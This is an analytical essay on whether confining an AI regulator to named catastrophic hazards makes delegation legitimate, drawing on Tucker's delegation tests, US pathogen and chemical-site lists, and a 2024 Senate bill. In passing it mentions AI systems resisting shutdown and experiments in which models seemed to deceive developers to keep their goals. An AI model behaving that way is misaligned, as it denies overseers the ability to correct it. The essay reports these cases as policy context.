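# Limiting AI regulators to specific catastrophic capabilities: does a narrow mandate make delegation legitimate?

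## What a narrow mandate is and the tests it is meant to pass

A narrow mandate is a legal remit that lets a regulator act only on named hazards, or only on harms above a stated size. In the simplest version for AI, a legislature names a few ways an AI system could contribute to a disaster, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. It gives a regulator power over those hazards only. The rest of AI policy (jobs, copyright, discrimination, children's use of chatbots, market power) stays with elected politicians, who may legislate on it or leave it alone.

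The proposal responds to a worry about delegation, in which a legislature gives decision-making power to unelected officials. AI changes faster than most legislatures write statutes, which is a reason to leave the details to specialists. But specialists with power over "AI" in general would soon decide questions about work, speech and wealth that citizens expect to settle by voting. Defenders of a narrow mandate think limiting regulators to a short list of hazards keeps most of the benefit of delegation and avoids most of this problem. Critics expect the list to cover the risks that are easiest to name and to miss some of the worst ones, which they think are hard to name.

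Much of this dispute is about which kinds of harm can be put on a list. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do something dangerous that comes from using an AI system. A model that only repeats what any library already holds gives very little uplift. Loss of control means an AI system acts outside the limits set by its developer or user, who cannot reliably stop or correct it. It can happen without any malicious person. Structural harm, such as concentrated power or displaced work, builds up across many systems and decisions rather than in a single incident. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), counts large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons among the risks of the most advanced systems, and these are largely matters of uplift. It also counts highly autonomous operation and the deception of developers,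 which are closer to loss of control. Structural harm is not among its examples.

### The five delegation tests

Paul Tucker was a central banker for over thirty years and deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013. His book *Unelected Power* (2018) is about insulated agencies, which are public bodies that elected politicians cannot direct day to day, such as independent central banks. He thought democracies had set up many of these bodies without any principle for deciding which powers they should hold. Expertise alone could not justify taking a decision away from politicians, in his view, because an expert body can publish advice and leave the decision to them.

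*Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, reprints Paul Tucker's conditions from the appendix of his book *Unelected Power*. The first five are the delegation tests.

1. The legislature can specify the goal, and outsiders can monitor whether the agency is meeting it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, does badly here. Its principal duties are to further the interests of citizens in communications matters and of consumers in relevant markets, a formula that Tucker called "vague to the point of being vacuous" in Prospect's *Can it be right that Ofcom is so very powerful?* (2020).
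2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. There are no serious calls for volatile inflation or for more financial crises, Tucker observed in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, while American opinion on environmental policy is fractured.
3. Politicians cannot credibly commit to the goal themselves. A government may pledge never to pay for flood defences on a floodplain. Once enough households live there, it will find the pledge too costly to keep, and people who foresee this will move in anyway. The example comes from Tucker's chapter in a conference volume by Bisoni, Carletti and colleagues (2021), *Unelected power*.
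4. The agency and its overseers can confidently expect the tools to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them. Central banks have long practice in moving a short-term interest rate. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the newer tools for keeping a whole financial system resilient, whose effects Money and Banking considers far from reliably predictable.
5. The agency makes no large choices about distribution or society's values, and none that materially shift political power. Tax and social security are Tucker's examples of business that must therefore stay with politicians.

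The monitoring requirement in Test 1 comes from a separate list of design rules in the same appendix. It belongs with the goal because a goal doesn't constrain an agency if nobody can check whether the agency is pursuing it. Tucker (2020) wrote in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* that a promise to pursue something vague "is hardly commitment at all". The book's sixth and seventh criteria are that the legislature has committees capable of overseeing the agency and that society can give officials the kind of esteem that keeps them loyal to their task. These depend more on the country than on the wording of a mandate.

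Few existing bodies would do well on these tests. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of the book, calls them demanding and perhaps rarely met, and reports Tucker's admission that legislatures almost never meet the one requiring clear goals. Money and Banking compared the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, with the full list and found several mismatches, but still favoured keeping it independent. The tests are more useful for comparing designs than for deciding whether a body passes.

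### Why insulation raises the bar

Tucker defines an agency as insulated when it controls its own policy instruments, its policymakers have job security, and it does not need politicians to approve its budget every year. American agencies differ considerably in how insulated they are. The president has day-to-day leverage over the Environmental Protection Agency, which gives its decisions what Tucker calls "some democratic cover". The Securities and Exchange Commission has more distance from the president but needs Congress to approve its budget annually, so it follows shifts of opinion in Congress. The Federal Reserve is free of both pressures.

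The tests bite hardest at the Federal Reserve's end of that range, for a simple reason. Voters who dislike what a minister's department did can vote the government out, and the next minister can reverse the policy. They have no such remedy against officials with secure terms. Judges can check whether those officials obeyed the statute, but in Tucker's view a court cannot cure a democratic deficit. (Constitutional limits on delegation, which differ between the United States and the EU, are a separate matter: a grant of power can be lawful and still do poorly on all five tests.)

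A weak result on Tests 1, 2 or 5 does less damage when a minister directs the officials, because an elected person then settles any vague point in the statute or disputed choice of values, and answers for the decision. Tucker notes that writing binding rules is normally thought to need the active involvement of elected politicians, or at least their oversight, so an insulated agency is the exception that needs defending. Test 3 mostly does not apply to directed officials, because an office that a minister can overrule at any time adds no credibility to a promise.

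An AI regulator could sit anywhere on this range, and its position determines how much a narrow mandate has to accomplish. A loose remit might be enough for a unit inside a government department but not, on Tucker's account, for a commission with fixed terms and its own income. The usual argument for a specialist AI body is that legislators do not understand the technology. That argument supports an advisory institute at least as well as an independent regulator, so the case for insulation has to come from Test 3.

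### Three ways to narrow, and who falls under the law

People who call a bill narrow may mean quite different things by it.

A legislature can narrow a regulator's mandate by subject, listing the hazards on which the regulator may act. It can also narrow the mandate by size, setting a harm threshold, which is the amount of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, that a risk must be able to reach before the law applies. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had such a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise the bill as concerning "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Finally, a legislature can narrow the mandate by power, limiting what the regulator may do about a hazard. A weak regulator may only receive safety plans and publish them, while a stronger one may demand tests, require changes, impose fines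 or keep a model off the market. The regulator's power also depends on the trigger, which is the finding or event that allows or obliges it to act. A power that officials can use only after a serious accident is much smaller than the same power available on suspicion.

These limits are independent. A statute could cover any hazard that might kill a thousand people, which limits the size of the harm but not the subject. It could also cover only biological weapons but give the regulator very wide power, by letting it forbid any model it thinks unsafe in that respect. Tucker's design rules mostly concern power. Under them, an insulated agency should interfere with individual liberties no more than its purpose requires, should not write criminal law or bring prosecutions, and should not impose ruinous fines.

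A bill also has coverage criteria, which decide which companies have to comply. They set out who is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models as a given law defines them. These criteria are easy to confuse with the harm threshold, which sets which risks count, because both usually appear as numbers near the start of a bill.

Computing power has been the most familiar criterion. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a later amendment added that the computing had to cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research finding ties that number to catastrophic risk; it was a rough proxy for the next generation of models. The threshold could also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1 models of 2024 learned to reason at length before answering, so their performance depended heavily on the computing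 power spent on each question as well as on training. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. It is also unclear how to measure training compute, for instance whether to count failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

Their alternative is to decide which companies the law covers by their annual spending on AI research or computing power. Revenue is also a company-level measure and spares small firms, but it can miss a well-funded developer that has not yet begun to sell much. A capability criterion would target the danger directly by covering any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, but somebody must test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan also found the nature of the dangerous properties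 still "murky and contested".

Coverage matters for delegation as well as for accuracy, because any fixed threshold goes out of date and someone has to revise it. If the regulator revises it, the regulator decides whom it regulates, but under the first of Tucker's design rules, elected legislators should draw the boundaries of the regime. A statute can reduce this problem by fixing the method of revision or by requiring the legislature to vote on each change.

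### What narrowing does for each test

Tucker sorts public functions by whether they can satisfy his principles and whether politicians or an insulated agency control them. When politicians keep a function that could satisfy the principles, society forgoes a benefit. When a function cannot satisfy them, leaving it with politicians is "sensible", while giving it to an insulated agency creates a legitimacy problem that has no remedy. The argument for a narrow AI mandate amounts to sorting AI hazards one by one in this way, since AI as a whole is plainly not fit to delegate but some parts of it might be.

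An overseer cannot check whether a regulator has met a goal as vague as "make AI safe and beneficial." "Stop AI systems from helping people to make biological weapons" is a clear improvement, but specifying a goal takes more than naming a subject. Tucker contrasts a rule, such as a requirement that banks hold equity of at least a stated percentage of their assets, with a standard, such as a requirement that they hold enough capital to remain safe and sound. Both concern the same subject. An AI statute that requires developers to avoid "unreasonable" biological risk is a standard, and whoever interprets "unreasonable" makes the policy. Companies may follow the letter of a rule while evading its purpose, so some discretion is probably unavoidable. For central banks, Tucker proposes a clear, binding objective with discretion over how to meet it.

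Monitoring is harder still, because the events are rare. If no AI-assisted epidemic occurs for five years, the regulator may have done well or there may have been little danger. Central banks' emergency loans raise the same problem. Tucker (2016) observes in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?* that because these loans are rare, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the central bank is following a consistent policy. For financial stability, he wants politicians to set or approve how resilient the system must be under stress, and then to hold the agency to that standard. A similar approach could work for AI, with the legislature going beyond a list of hazards to state which demonstrated capabilities it will not tolerate without safeguards.

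Listing several hazards also gives a regulator several goals. Tucker, in his appendix, calls for multiple objectives to be ranked in strict order of priority. Congress set no such ranking when it charged the Federal Housing Finance Agency with extending home ownership, limiting risk and protecting financial stability, aims that The American Interest describes as clearly in tension. A regulator responsible for both cyber and biological hazards will have fewer conflicts of that kind, but it will have to decide how to divide its scarce testers between them.

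Narrowing looks strongest on Test 2. People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy can agree that strangers should not get help making a pathogen. Much of the disagreement, though, is about what to give up to prevent that. Citizens who all dread epidemics can disagree about how many months to delay a useful medical model for a small reduction in the chance of an attack, or whether a company may publish a model for anyone to download and modify if that makes later safeguards easy to remove. A harm threshold helps somewhat, since people will usually give up more to prevent ten thousand deaths than to prevent ten, but it does not settle how much to give up for a given reduction in risk.

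Narrowing a mandate does not by itself help it pass Test 3, because whether politicians can keep a promise depends on the pressures they face. For severe AI hazards, those pressures seem real. A government that has promised strict limits may want to relax them when a domestic company is about to release a profitable model or when a rival country seems to be ahead. The damage from relaxing them may never come, or may come under a successor. But Tucker warns that commitment problems run through every part of government, so finding one cannot be a sufficient reason to delegate. A list of covered capabilities can still make a commitment more precise and therefore more embarrassing to break.

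Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet add a condition from economic theory. In their model, society can use a narrow mandate to constrain policymakers whose bias is large. The mandate is credible if the bias comes from time inconsistency, meaning that the same policymaker will later be tempted to abandon a plan that looked right at the outset, but not if policymakers simply want different things. A narrow mandate for an AI regulator may therefore last if governments of every party want to keep limits on weapons but fear they will later be tempted to relax them. If one party thinks the limits are in the wrong place, insulating the regulator from politics will probably not preserve the mandate.

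A short list helps a regulator meet Test 4 because the regulator can hire the right people and others can check their work. Microbiologists and security researchers outside the AI companies can judge whether a test of biological or hacking ability means anything. In mid-2025, the outside expertise for judging tests of loss of control was weaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments in which advanced models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, and report a dispute over whether this predicts behaviour in ordinary use. They conclude that reducing such uncertainty is perhaps the chief task of regulation for the time being. The need to reduce uncertainty is a sound reason to give a regulator powers to collect information, but a poor reason to give an insulated agency the power to prohibit, because Test 4 calls for tools that people already expect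 to work. Narrowing the agency's powers can help here in a way that narrowing its subject cannot, because an agency that may only inspect and report needs much less confidence in its tools than one that may ban.

A narrow mandate helps most obviously with Test 5. A regulator confined to weapons and cyberattacks cannot set policy on wages or political speech. But its decisions will still produce winners and losers. An expensive testing duty favours companies that can afford it, and an agency that can halt a very large company's main product holds political power even if it does not seek it. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019) raises a version of this objection about central banks. It argues that monetary policy now has significant distributive consequences, so a strict ban on distributional choices would end central bank independence, and that this would be undesirable.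 The ban is easier to defend as Tucker applies it. He objects to an agency that acts in order to redistribute, but accepts side effects that legislators broadly foresaw when they wrote the law. On that reading, the legislature has to confront the likely side effects of an AI mandate, including those on small developers and openly published models, before it grants the mandate.

### When a crisis falls outside the mandate

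Tucker also demands that the law set out beforehand what happens when the agency reaches the limits of its powers during a disaster and could do more to contain it. This demand matters more the narrower the mandate is. Tucker's central point is that unelected officials should not change those limits themselves. Under US legislation passed after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve needs the treasury secretary's permission for certain emergency lending, and the secretary must first consult the president. The Bank of England needs the chancellor's permission to go beyond its published framework for such lending. A related rule is that the agency should try to consult key elected politicians before using a legal power in a way nobody ever imagined.

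The serious objection is that a legislature may be unable to act, or to authorise anyone else to act, when the danger is grave and the agency could save people by stepping outside its remit. Tucker replies that the elected executive must then choose. He concedes that he has no clean answer for a case where the president's open approval would itself make things worse. He advises reducing the range of situations that neither a contingency plan nor an agreed democratic procedure covers. In Economics Observatory's *Do we need a new constitution for central banking?* he proposes a fast procedure for legislators to add powers temporarily, provided that the new powers are consistent with the agency's core mandate.

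That proviso raises a drafting problem for AI. Suppose a statute's stated purpose is to prevent AI from helping with biological and chemical weapons, and the emergency turns out to be an AI system that its developer cannot shut down. Power over that system would be a hastily written new mandate, since it would not naturally extend the core one. If the stated purpose were instead to prevent mass-casualty harm from AI, and the statute listed weapons as the hazards on which the regulator may act for now, a temporary addition to the list would fit as long as the system threatened lives on that scale. The drawback is that a broad statement of purpose encourages officials and courts to interpret the list loosely even when there is no emergency.

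Mandates also widen without any emergency. Ofcom inherited its oldest functions from a telecommunications regulator set up when Britain privatised its utilities. As Prospect recounts, mergers in the early 2000s added broadcasting standards, oversight of the BBC's output followed in 2016, and by 2020 the government planned to add harmful content on social media. When the BBC came under Ofcom's oversight, there was little public discussion of whether a body designed for economic regulation was fit to hold so much power. An AI regulator that begins with two hazards and a good technical staff will be the obvious body to handle a third, and each addition needs to pass the same five tests as the original grant.

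## Hazard lists outside AI: dangerous pathogens and chemical sites

The United States has used lists to limit what two regulators may act on. One list, based on a 2002 statute, names germs and toxins that laboratories may not hold without registering. The other named chemicals that terrorists might steal or release, and was used to regulate chemical plants from 2007 until Congress let the authority expire in 2023. Both regulators belonged to departments whose heads the president can dismiss, rather than to insulated agencies. Their history is therefore weak evidence on whether officials with secure terms could hold such powers, but better evidence on how a list works in practice over twenty years.

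### The pathogen list

Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act in 2002, the year after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The act requires the secretary of health and human services to keep a list of biological agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety. Congress left the choice of agents and toxins to the secretary but set criteria, which the department's latest revision in the Federal Register (2024) restates: what exposure does to people, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches them, whether drugs and vaccines work against it, and any other criteria the secretary considers appropriate. Officials have used that last, open-ended criterion to consider how easily someone could produce or genetically alter an agent, how hard it would be to clean up, and how much an outbreak would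 burden hospitals.

The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, also requires the secretary to consult other departments and outside scientists. A parallel statute has the secretary of agriculture keep a list of threats to animals and plants. Unlike the health statute, it explicitly requires officials to consider whether the damage done by listing an agent would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving it off. APHIS, the agriculture department's animal and plant health service, says this is because strict rules on holding an organism also limit research into treating the disease.

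APHIS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly run the two lists as the Federal Select Agent Program. The program's combined list, *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025), has 63 entries. Thirty-six concern human health, eight concern both people and animals, and the rest concern livestock or crops. The list includes Ebola, ricin, foot-and-mouth disease and a bacterium that rots potatoes. Fifteen entries are marked Tier 1 because their misuse would be most dangerous. Some weakened strains and small amounts of toxin are exempt.

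A laboratory that wants to work with anything on the list must register. The FBI checks each person who will have access, inspectors visit with or without notice, and the laboratory must promptly report any theft, loss or release. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's public annual report, 230 institutions were registered in 2024 and inspectors made 196 visits. The program had 8,902 active personal risk assessments and refused access to 18 people. Laboratories reported no thefts and filed 273 reports of releases, none of which led to illness or spread outside the laboratory.

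The program does well on Test 1, at least on monitoring. A laboratory manager can look up whether a sample needs registration, and an outsider can count inspections. It is much harder to know whether the program has prevented any attack, since careful scientists might have kept these germs locked up anyway.

### A two-year review that took nearly five

The statute requires the secretary to review and republish the list at least every two years. The review that ended in January 2025 began with a call for comments in March 2020.

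The little dispute there was mostly concerned three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. Brucellosis rarely passes from person to person, kills few of those it infects, and responds to antibiotics. Of the 335 comments that CDC received in 2020, 325 favoured removing at least one of the species from the list and two favoured keeping them. A committee of federal experts met seven times and finished in December 2020. The department published its proposal in January 2024, received 37 more comments on *Brucella*, all in favour of removal, and removed the three species from the list, effective January 16, 2025.

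The delay prolonged restrictions that commenters said had slowed work on vaccines and diagnostic tests and discouraged people from entering the field. Meanwhile, ranchers were relying on tests that gave false positives. In 2024 the three species were still among the agents that laboratories most often registered with CDC, so much of the program's effort was going into organisms that almost no commenters thought it should cover.

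In its companion rule, also in the Federal Register (2024), the agriculture department says the review "was initiated within 2 years of the completion of the previous biennial review". On that reading, a review that starts on time has no deadline for finishing. The recent revision took about a year to go from proposal to final rule, about as long as an earlier one recorded in the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012). The three-year delay came between the experts' last meeting and the proposal. The covid-19 pandemic probably explains some of it, but the statute sets no penalty for lateness, whatever the cause.

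Officials can add a new danger to the list quickly once they notice it. In November 2021, during the slow review, the health department added laboratory-made hybrids of the 2003 SARS virus and the covid-19 virus through an interim rule that took effect immediately. Removing an entry that no longer belongs takes much longer, perhaps because nobody at the department gets blamed for leaving it on the list.

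A delay this long would matter more for AI. The 58 months between the first call for comments and the new list began before the release of GPT-3 and ended after the release of OpenAI's o1. A list of dangerous AI capabilities made on the same schedule would be out of date before it was published, unless the regulator had something like the interim rule. But an interim rule lets officials act first and hear objections later, which is the kind of freedom a narrow mandate is supposed to limit.

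### Horsepox, and the trouble with names

A list of dangerous organisms controls access to samples. This works as long as people can get those organisms only from nature or from someone who already has them.

In 2017 news broke that a laboratory at the University of Alberta had made live horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that virologists believe is extinct in the wild. Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published the work in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018. They were trying to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people. The experiment alarmed biosecurity specialists because it suggested that someone might one day make smallpox without obtaining a sample.

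The Federal Select Agent Program had no authority over a Canadian laboratory, and it would have had little over the same work in Ohio, because its *Select Agents and Toxins List* includes both forms of the smallpox virus but not horsepox. The list would cover finished smallpox virus however someone made it. But people were worried about the demonstration of a method, which was done on an organism that nobody had a reason to list.

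Officials have tried to address the problem one entry at a time. The list covers reconstructed 1918 influenza virus if it contains any portion of the coding regions of all eight gene segments. It covers the SARS hybrids by describing the manipulation that produces them, while the ordinary covid-19 virus is not listed. Newcastle disease virus, which kills poultry, is covered only if the strain is virulent, as defined by a test on day-old chicks or by the sequence at one site on one protein. According to a footnote, failing to find the virulent sequence does not confirm that the virus is harmless. Entries like these come much closer to regulating what an organism does, but each required someone to think of the particular danger beforehand.

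Regulators could try to define listed pathogens by genetic sequence alone instead of by name. A committee of the US National Academies examined this option in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010). It thought a workable system was possible for deciding whether a sequence is close enough to a listed organism to count as that organism, which would help with modified versions of known pathogens. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict from an unfamiliar sequence whether the organism would be dangerous, and that nobody would be able to in the near future. Traits such as virulence and ease of spread depend on many genes acting together and on the host.

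Classification makes the boundary of each entry sharper but adds no entries. A regulator that wants to reach unlisted dangers needs prediction, and where prediction is poor it has to fall back on somebody's judgement. (Measuring the uplift from an AI system meets a related difficulty.)

### Regulating by function

Federal policy on risky research has moved in that direction over the past decade and a half. A 2012 policy covered only experiments that involved one of fifteen named agents and might produce one of seven worrying effects, such as making a vaccine useless. A broader 2024 policy was to replace it and three other policy documents from May 6, 2025, according to a Congressional Research Service report hosted by FAS.

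Texas Tech University's guide for its researchers shows how the main category of the new policy was meant to work. First, the organism had to be on a list, which included every select agent. Second, the experiment had to be one that could have any of a set of outcomes, such as making a host population more susceptible to disease. Finally, the university or the funding agency had to judge whether the work was in fact research of concern. A second category covered pathogens with pandemic potential, which the policy defined largely by how they might spread and how much harm they might do.

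Two strangers would agree on the answer to the first question but might disagree on the last. Regulating by function covers dangers that a list would miss, but scientists have a harder time knowing in advance whether the rule applies, and overseers have a harder time knowing whether officials applied it properly. The policy therefore gives up some of the clarity that Test 1 requires.

Rules on DNA synthesis followed a similar course. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Suppliers were to look first for sequences from regulated organisms and, from October 2026, also for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even from unlisted organisms. Both the framework and the research policy worked mainly as conditions on federal funding, so a privately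 funded laboratory could operate outside them.

On May 5, 2025, the day before the research policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and the synthesis framework within 90. The order kept the functional approach and defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" by its effects, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The deadlines passed that summer without replacements, and the function-based rules were still unsettled at the start of 2026.

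The organism list stayed in place. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, checked in February 2026, still ends its human-health section at the same thirty-sixth entry, plague. The list has an act of Congress behind it and a settled procedure for changing it, while the function-based rules had neither, so a new president could send them back for rewriting by signing an order. This difference should worry anyone who hopes to cover the gaps in a statutory list with executive policy.

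### Chemicals by name and weight

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began as one section of a 2006 homeland security spending act, which required the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for high-risk chemical plants. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of that department, ran the program in its later years.

GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, explains how the list worked. An appendix to the regulations named more than 300 "chemicals of interest" and gave each a threshold quantity or concentration. It grouped them by risk: a release at the site, theft for use elsewhere, or sabotage. A plant that held a listed chemical above the threshold had to report to CISA, which then decided whether the site was high-risk. By 2023 CISA classed about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000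 chemical facilities as high-risk.

CISA sorted these sites into four tiers, with Tier 1 for the greatest risk, and expected more of the riskier sites. When it began checking staff against the government's terrorist watchlist in 2015, it started with the riskiest sites and reached the rest only in 2019. Each high-risk site wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards, on matters such as fencing, access control and computer security. Inspectors checked whether the site was following its plan, and CISA could order corrections. The 2006 act limited the program's power as well as its subject. Officials could reject a plan for failing to meet the standards, but not for lacking a particular measure such as a guard post.

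A threshold in pounds is about as clear as a legal trigger can be, and it tracks the danger fairly well, because more of a toxic gas can kill more people. The computing thresholds in AI bills are also numbers, but their connection to danger is much looser. CFATS coverage did not depend on the hazard alone, however. Congress exempted port facilities covered by a maritime security law, sites belonging to the defence and energy departments, and public water systems and sewage works. Many of the water and sewage facilities store chlorine, which is just as dangerous at an exempt site.

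A clear list also did not produce quick results. A congressman complained at a hearing that officials had approved none of more than 4,000 site plans by the end of 2011 (The Washington Times, 2012). In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, blew up and killed fifteen people. It had held ammonium nitrate far above the reporting threshold and had never reported it to the department. A year later, Republican Senate staff found that the government had inspected almost none of the sites it considered high-risk and had underestimated the threat to densely populated cities (Insurance Journal, 2014).

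The program did improve. HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*, an article written from inside CISA to argue for renewal, reports that inspectors averaged 160 inspections a month before the lapse and found security gaps in more than a third of them. Those figures come from an interested party, but they describe a working inspectorate. Building it took most of a decade, even though the statute had defined the hazard from the start.

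### How the authority lapsed

CFATS always had an expiry date. Congress extended it four times, most recently in July 2020, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. CFATS survived an earlier deadline only because a last-minute Senate deal gave it fifteen more months (The Washington Times, 2019).

In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year renewal. Senate leaders then tried to pass the bill by a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, the Senate left for its summer break, and the authority expired at the end of the month. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) treated the lapse as temporary, as most people did. Paul thought the rules duplicated others and favoured large firms that could bear the cost, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means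 rules will not be enforced*. He also argued that companies had protected and insured expensive plants before the government got involved. One answer is that a company insures its own losses, while much of the harm from a toxic cloud would fall on the neighbours.

Paul could not have ended the program alone. Senate leaders could have scheduled a debate and an ordinary vote, which takes days of floor time, but they did not. ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) reported that six months later, the head of a chemical distributors' association said Paul was still the main obstacle to a standalone bill. The regulated companies wanted the program restored. Since January 2025, Paul has chaired the Senate committee that would normally handle a renewal.

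The program has not resumed. GAO found in September 2026 that CISA could neither require plants to report their chemicals nor enforce a security plan. ChemLock, a voluntary advice service, took over some of the work. But active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year as the administration cut the workforce, and most on-site assessments stopped. Companies told GAO that they most missed the watchlist checks, because only the government has the list. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but the department declined, citing legal, privacy and resource difficulties.

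It is hard to say how much safety was lost when the program lapsed. The checks had covered about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist. Those 13 might have had access to dangerous chemicals, which supporters can cite in the program's favour. A sceptic can reply that 13 is few for so many checks, although they cost only about $500,000 a year. CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security. It also no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could review, so Congress has lost much of the evidence it would need to decide whether Paul was right.

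### What an expiry date does

A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This appeals to people worried about unelected power because politicians have to review the list and officials cannot keep a mandate that voters have turned against. The appeal is stronger for AI, because a list may be badly outdated three years after it is written.

The CFATS lapse is awkward for this argument because voters had not turned against the program. A 409 to 1 vote is about as good a result on Test 2, stable public preferences, as a regulator could get. The mandate ended because its sunset clause meant it would expire unless a busy chamber, in which one member can slow things down, acted to renew it. A legislature may fail to act for reasons unrelated to the merits. This is also a problem under Test 3. If the point of delegation is to keep a promise that politicians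 would otherwise let slip, a mandate that disappears whenever they are distracted fails to do that.

Expiring powers often survive because Congress attaches their renewal to a bill it has to pass. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) explains that a stopgap spending law of September 2, 2026, extended the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees for chemical reviews to December 11, although Congress had put off the wider reform it was considering. This keeps the program running, but legislators who vote for a whole budget have hardly reconsidered the fee. A sunset clause can therefore let a power lapse when few people want it to, or lead to its renewal with little scrutiny. The pathogen list shows that a permanent statute with mandatory reviews by officials can also fail, in a different way.

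A statute with an expiry date could guarantee a floor vote before that date, so that no single member can prevent one. It could also let the regulator's power to give orders expire while the duty to report continues. Under CFATS, the federal chemical security program, the power and the duty ended on the same day. CISA estimated that within four months at least 180 new sites had acquired dangerous chemicals that it could no longer require them to report.

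## Weapons-only proposals in the US Senate, and whether the hazards can be measured

The narrowest AI mandates that American legislators have proposed would confine a regulator to weapons, or to weapons and cyberattacks. As with the pathogen list, almost everyone wants to prevent these harms. An inspector can check whether a freezer holds anthrax, but an official judging whether an AI model gives dangerous help has to estimate what people could do with it that they could not do before. The case for these proposals therefore depends heavily on how good those estimates are.

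### The 2024 bill

Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the most fully drafted weapons-only proposal on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a copy of the bill in an online archive of AI laws, lists five risks: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with power to keep a model off the market.

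Two clauses limit the office to the five risks on its list. It could not require developers to test for any other risk, and its standards for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws) could only address ways of reducing those five. A model that treated job applicants unfairly would fall outside its authority, as would one that resisted being switched off, unless officials could tie that resistance to a weapon or a cyberattack. The office could still study other dangers, and would have to report to Congress on "unforeseen challenges and new risks" within three years and then at least every two years. This split is sensible because Test 4 is less strict for officials who only study a risk.

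The bill covers a narrow range of subjects and grants broad power over them, but it sets no harm threshold. An insufficiently mitigated cyber risk "to national security" might mean an attack that blacks out a region or the theft of files from one agency, and the under secretary running the office would decide which counted.

The law would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and available to people in the United States. They would also have to be either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or hacking. A specialist biology model trained with less computing would not be covered, however good it was at designing toxins. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the senators did not copy it. The power to prohibit would apply only to deployment,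 which means giving someone outside the company access, so a developer could go on using a dangerous model internally.

At least every two years, the commerce secretary would send Congress any recommended changes to the definition of a covered model, based on what models could do in the five areas. The changes would take effect only if Congress passed another law. Tucker would approve, since elected legislators would still decide which models the regime covers. But this would slow updates. The health department was slow to revise its pathogen list even though it could make the changes itself, and here Congress, which let the popular chemical security program lapse, would have to act. A guaranteed vote on each recommendation within a few months would have left the decision with legislators while preventing them from simply ignoring it.

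### How the office would decide

A developer that wanted to release a covered model would first run an evaluation designed by the office, then submit the results with notice of its plans. The under secretary could open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. Officials would compare the results with a standard rubric and decide whether the developer had "sufficiently mitigated" the dangerous outputs. If it had not, the under secretary could prohibit deployment, and would notify the developer within five days and explain the decision. The developer could ask for a second review, which would take up to another 90 days.

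The evaluation would measure uplift, meaning any increase in a person's ability to create one of the listed threats over a baseline set by the under secretary. The baseline is defined as a person's ability to do so without access to a covered frontier model. That person may still have a smaller, older or specialist model. As those improve, the baseline rises, and the measured uplift from the newest model shrinks even if a novice using it is more dangerous than any novice before. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, avoids this drift by comparing new models with the tools available in 2021. But this method counts help that people can already get elsewhere as uplift from the new model. An official could clear a model on one baseline and block it on the other, and most voters would never hear of the choice.

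The office would be subject to political control. The president would appoint the under secretary with the Senate's consent, and up to 50 staff would be exempt from the usual civil service rules on hiring and removal. Eight named departments and agencies, including Energy and the National Security Agency, would each lend at least one employee. Congress would receive the rubrics and an annual count of reviews with their outcomes. This political control makes vague phrases like "sufficiently mitigated" less troubling, but it also gives up most of what Test 3 covers. A president who wanted a favoured company's model released could pressure or replace the under secretary.

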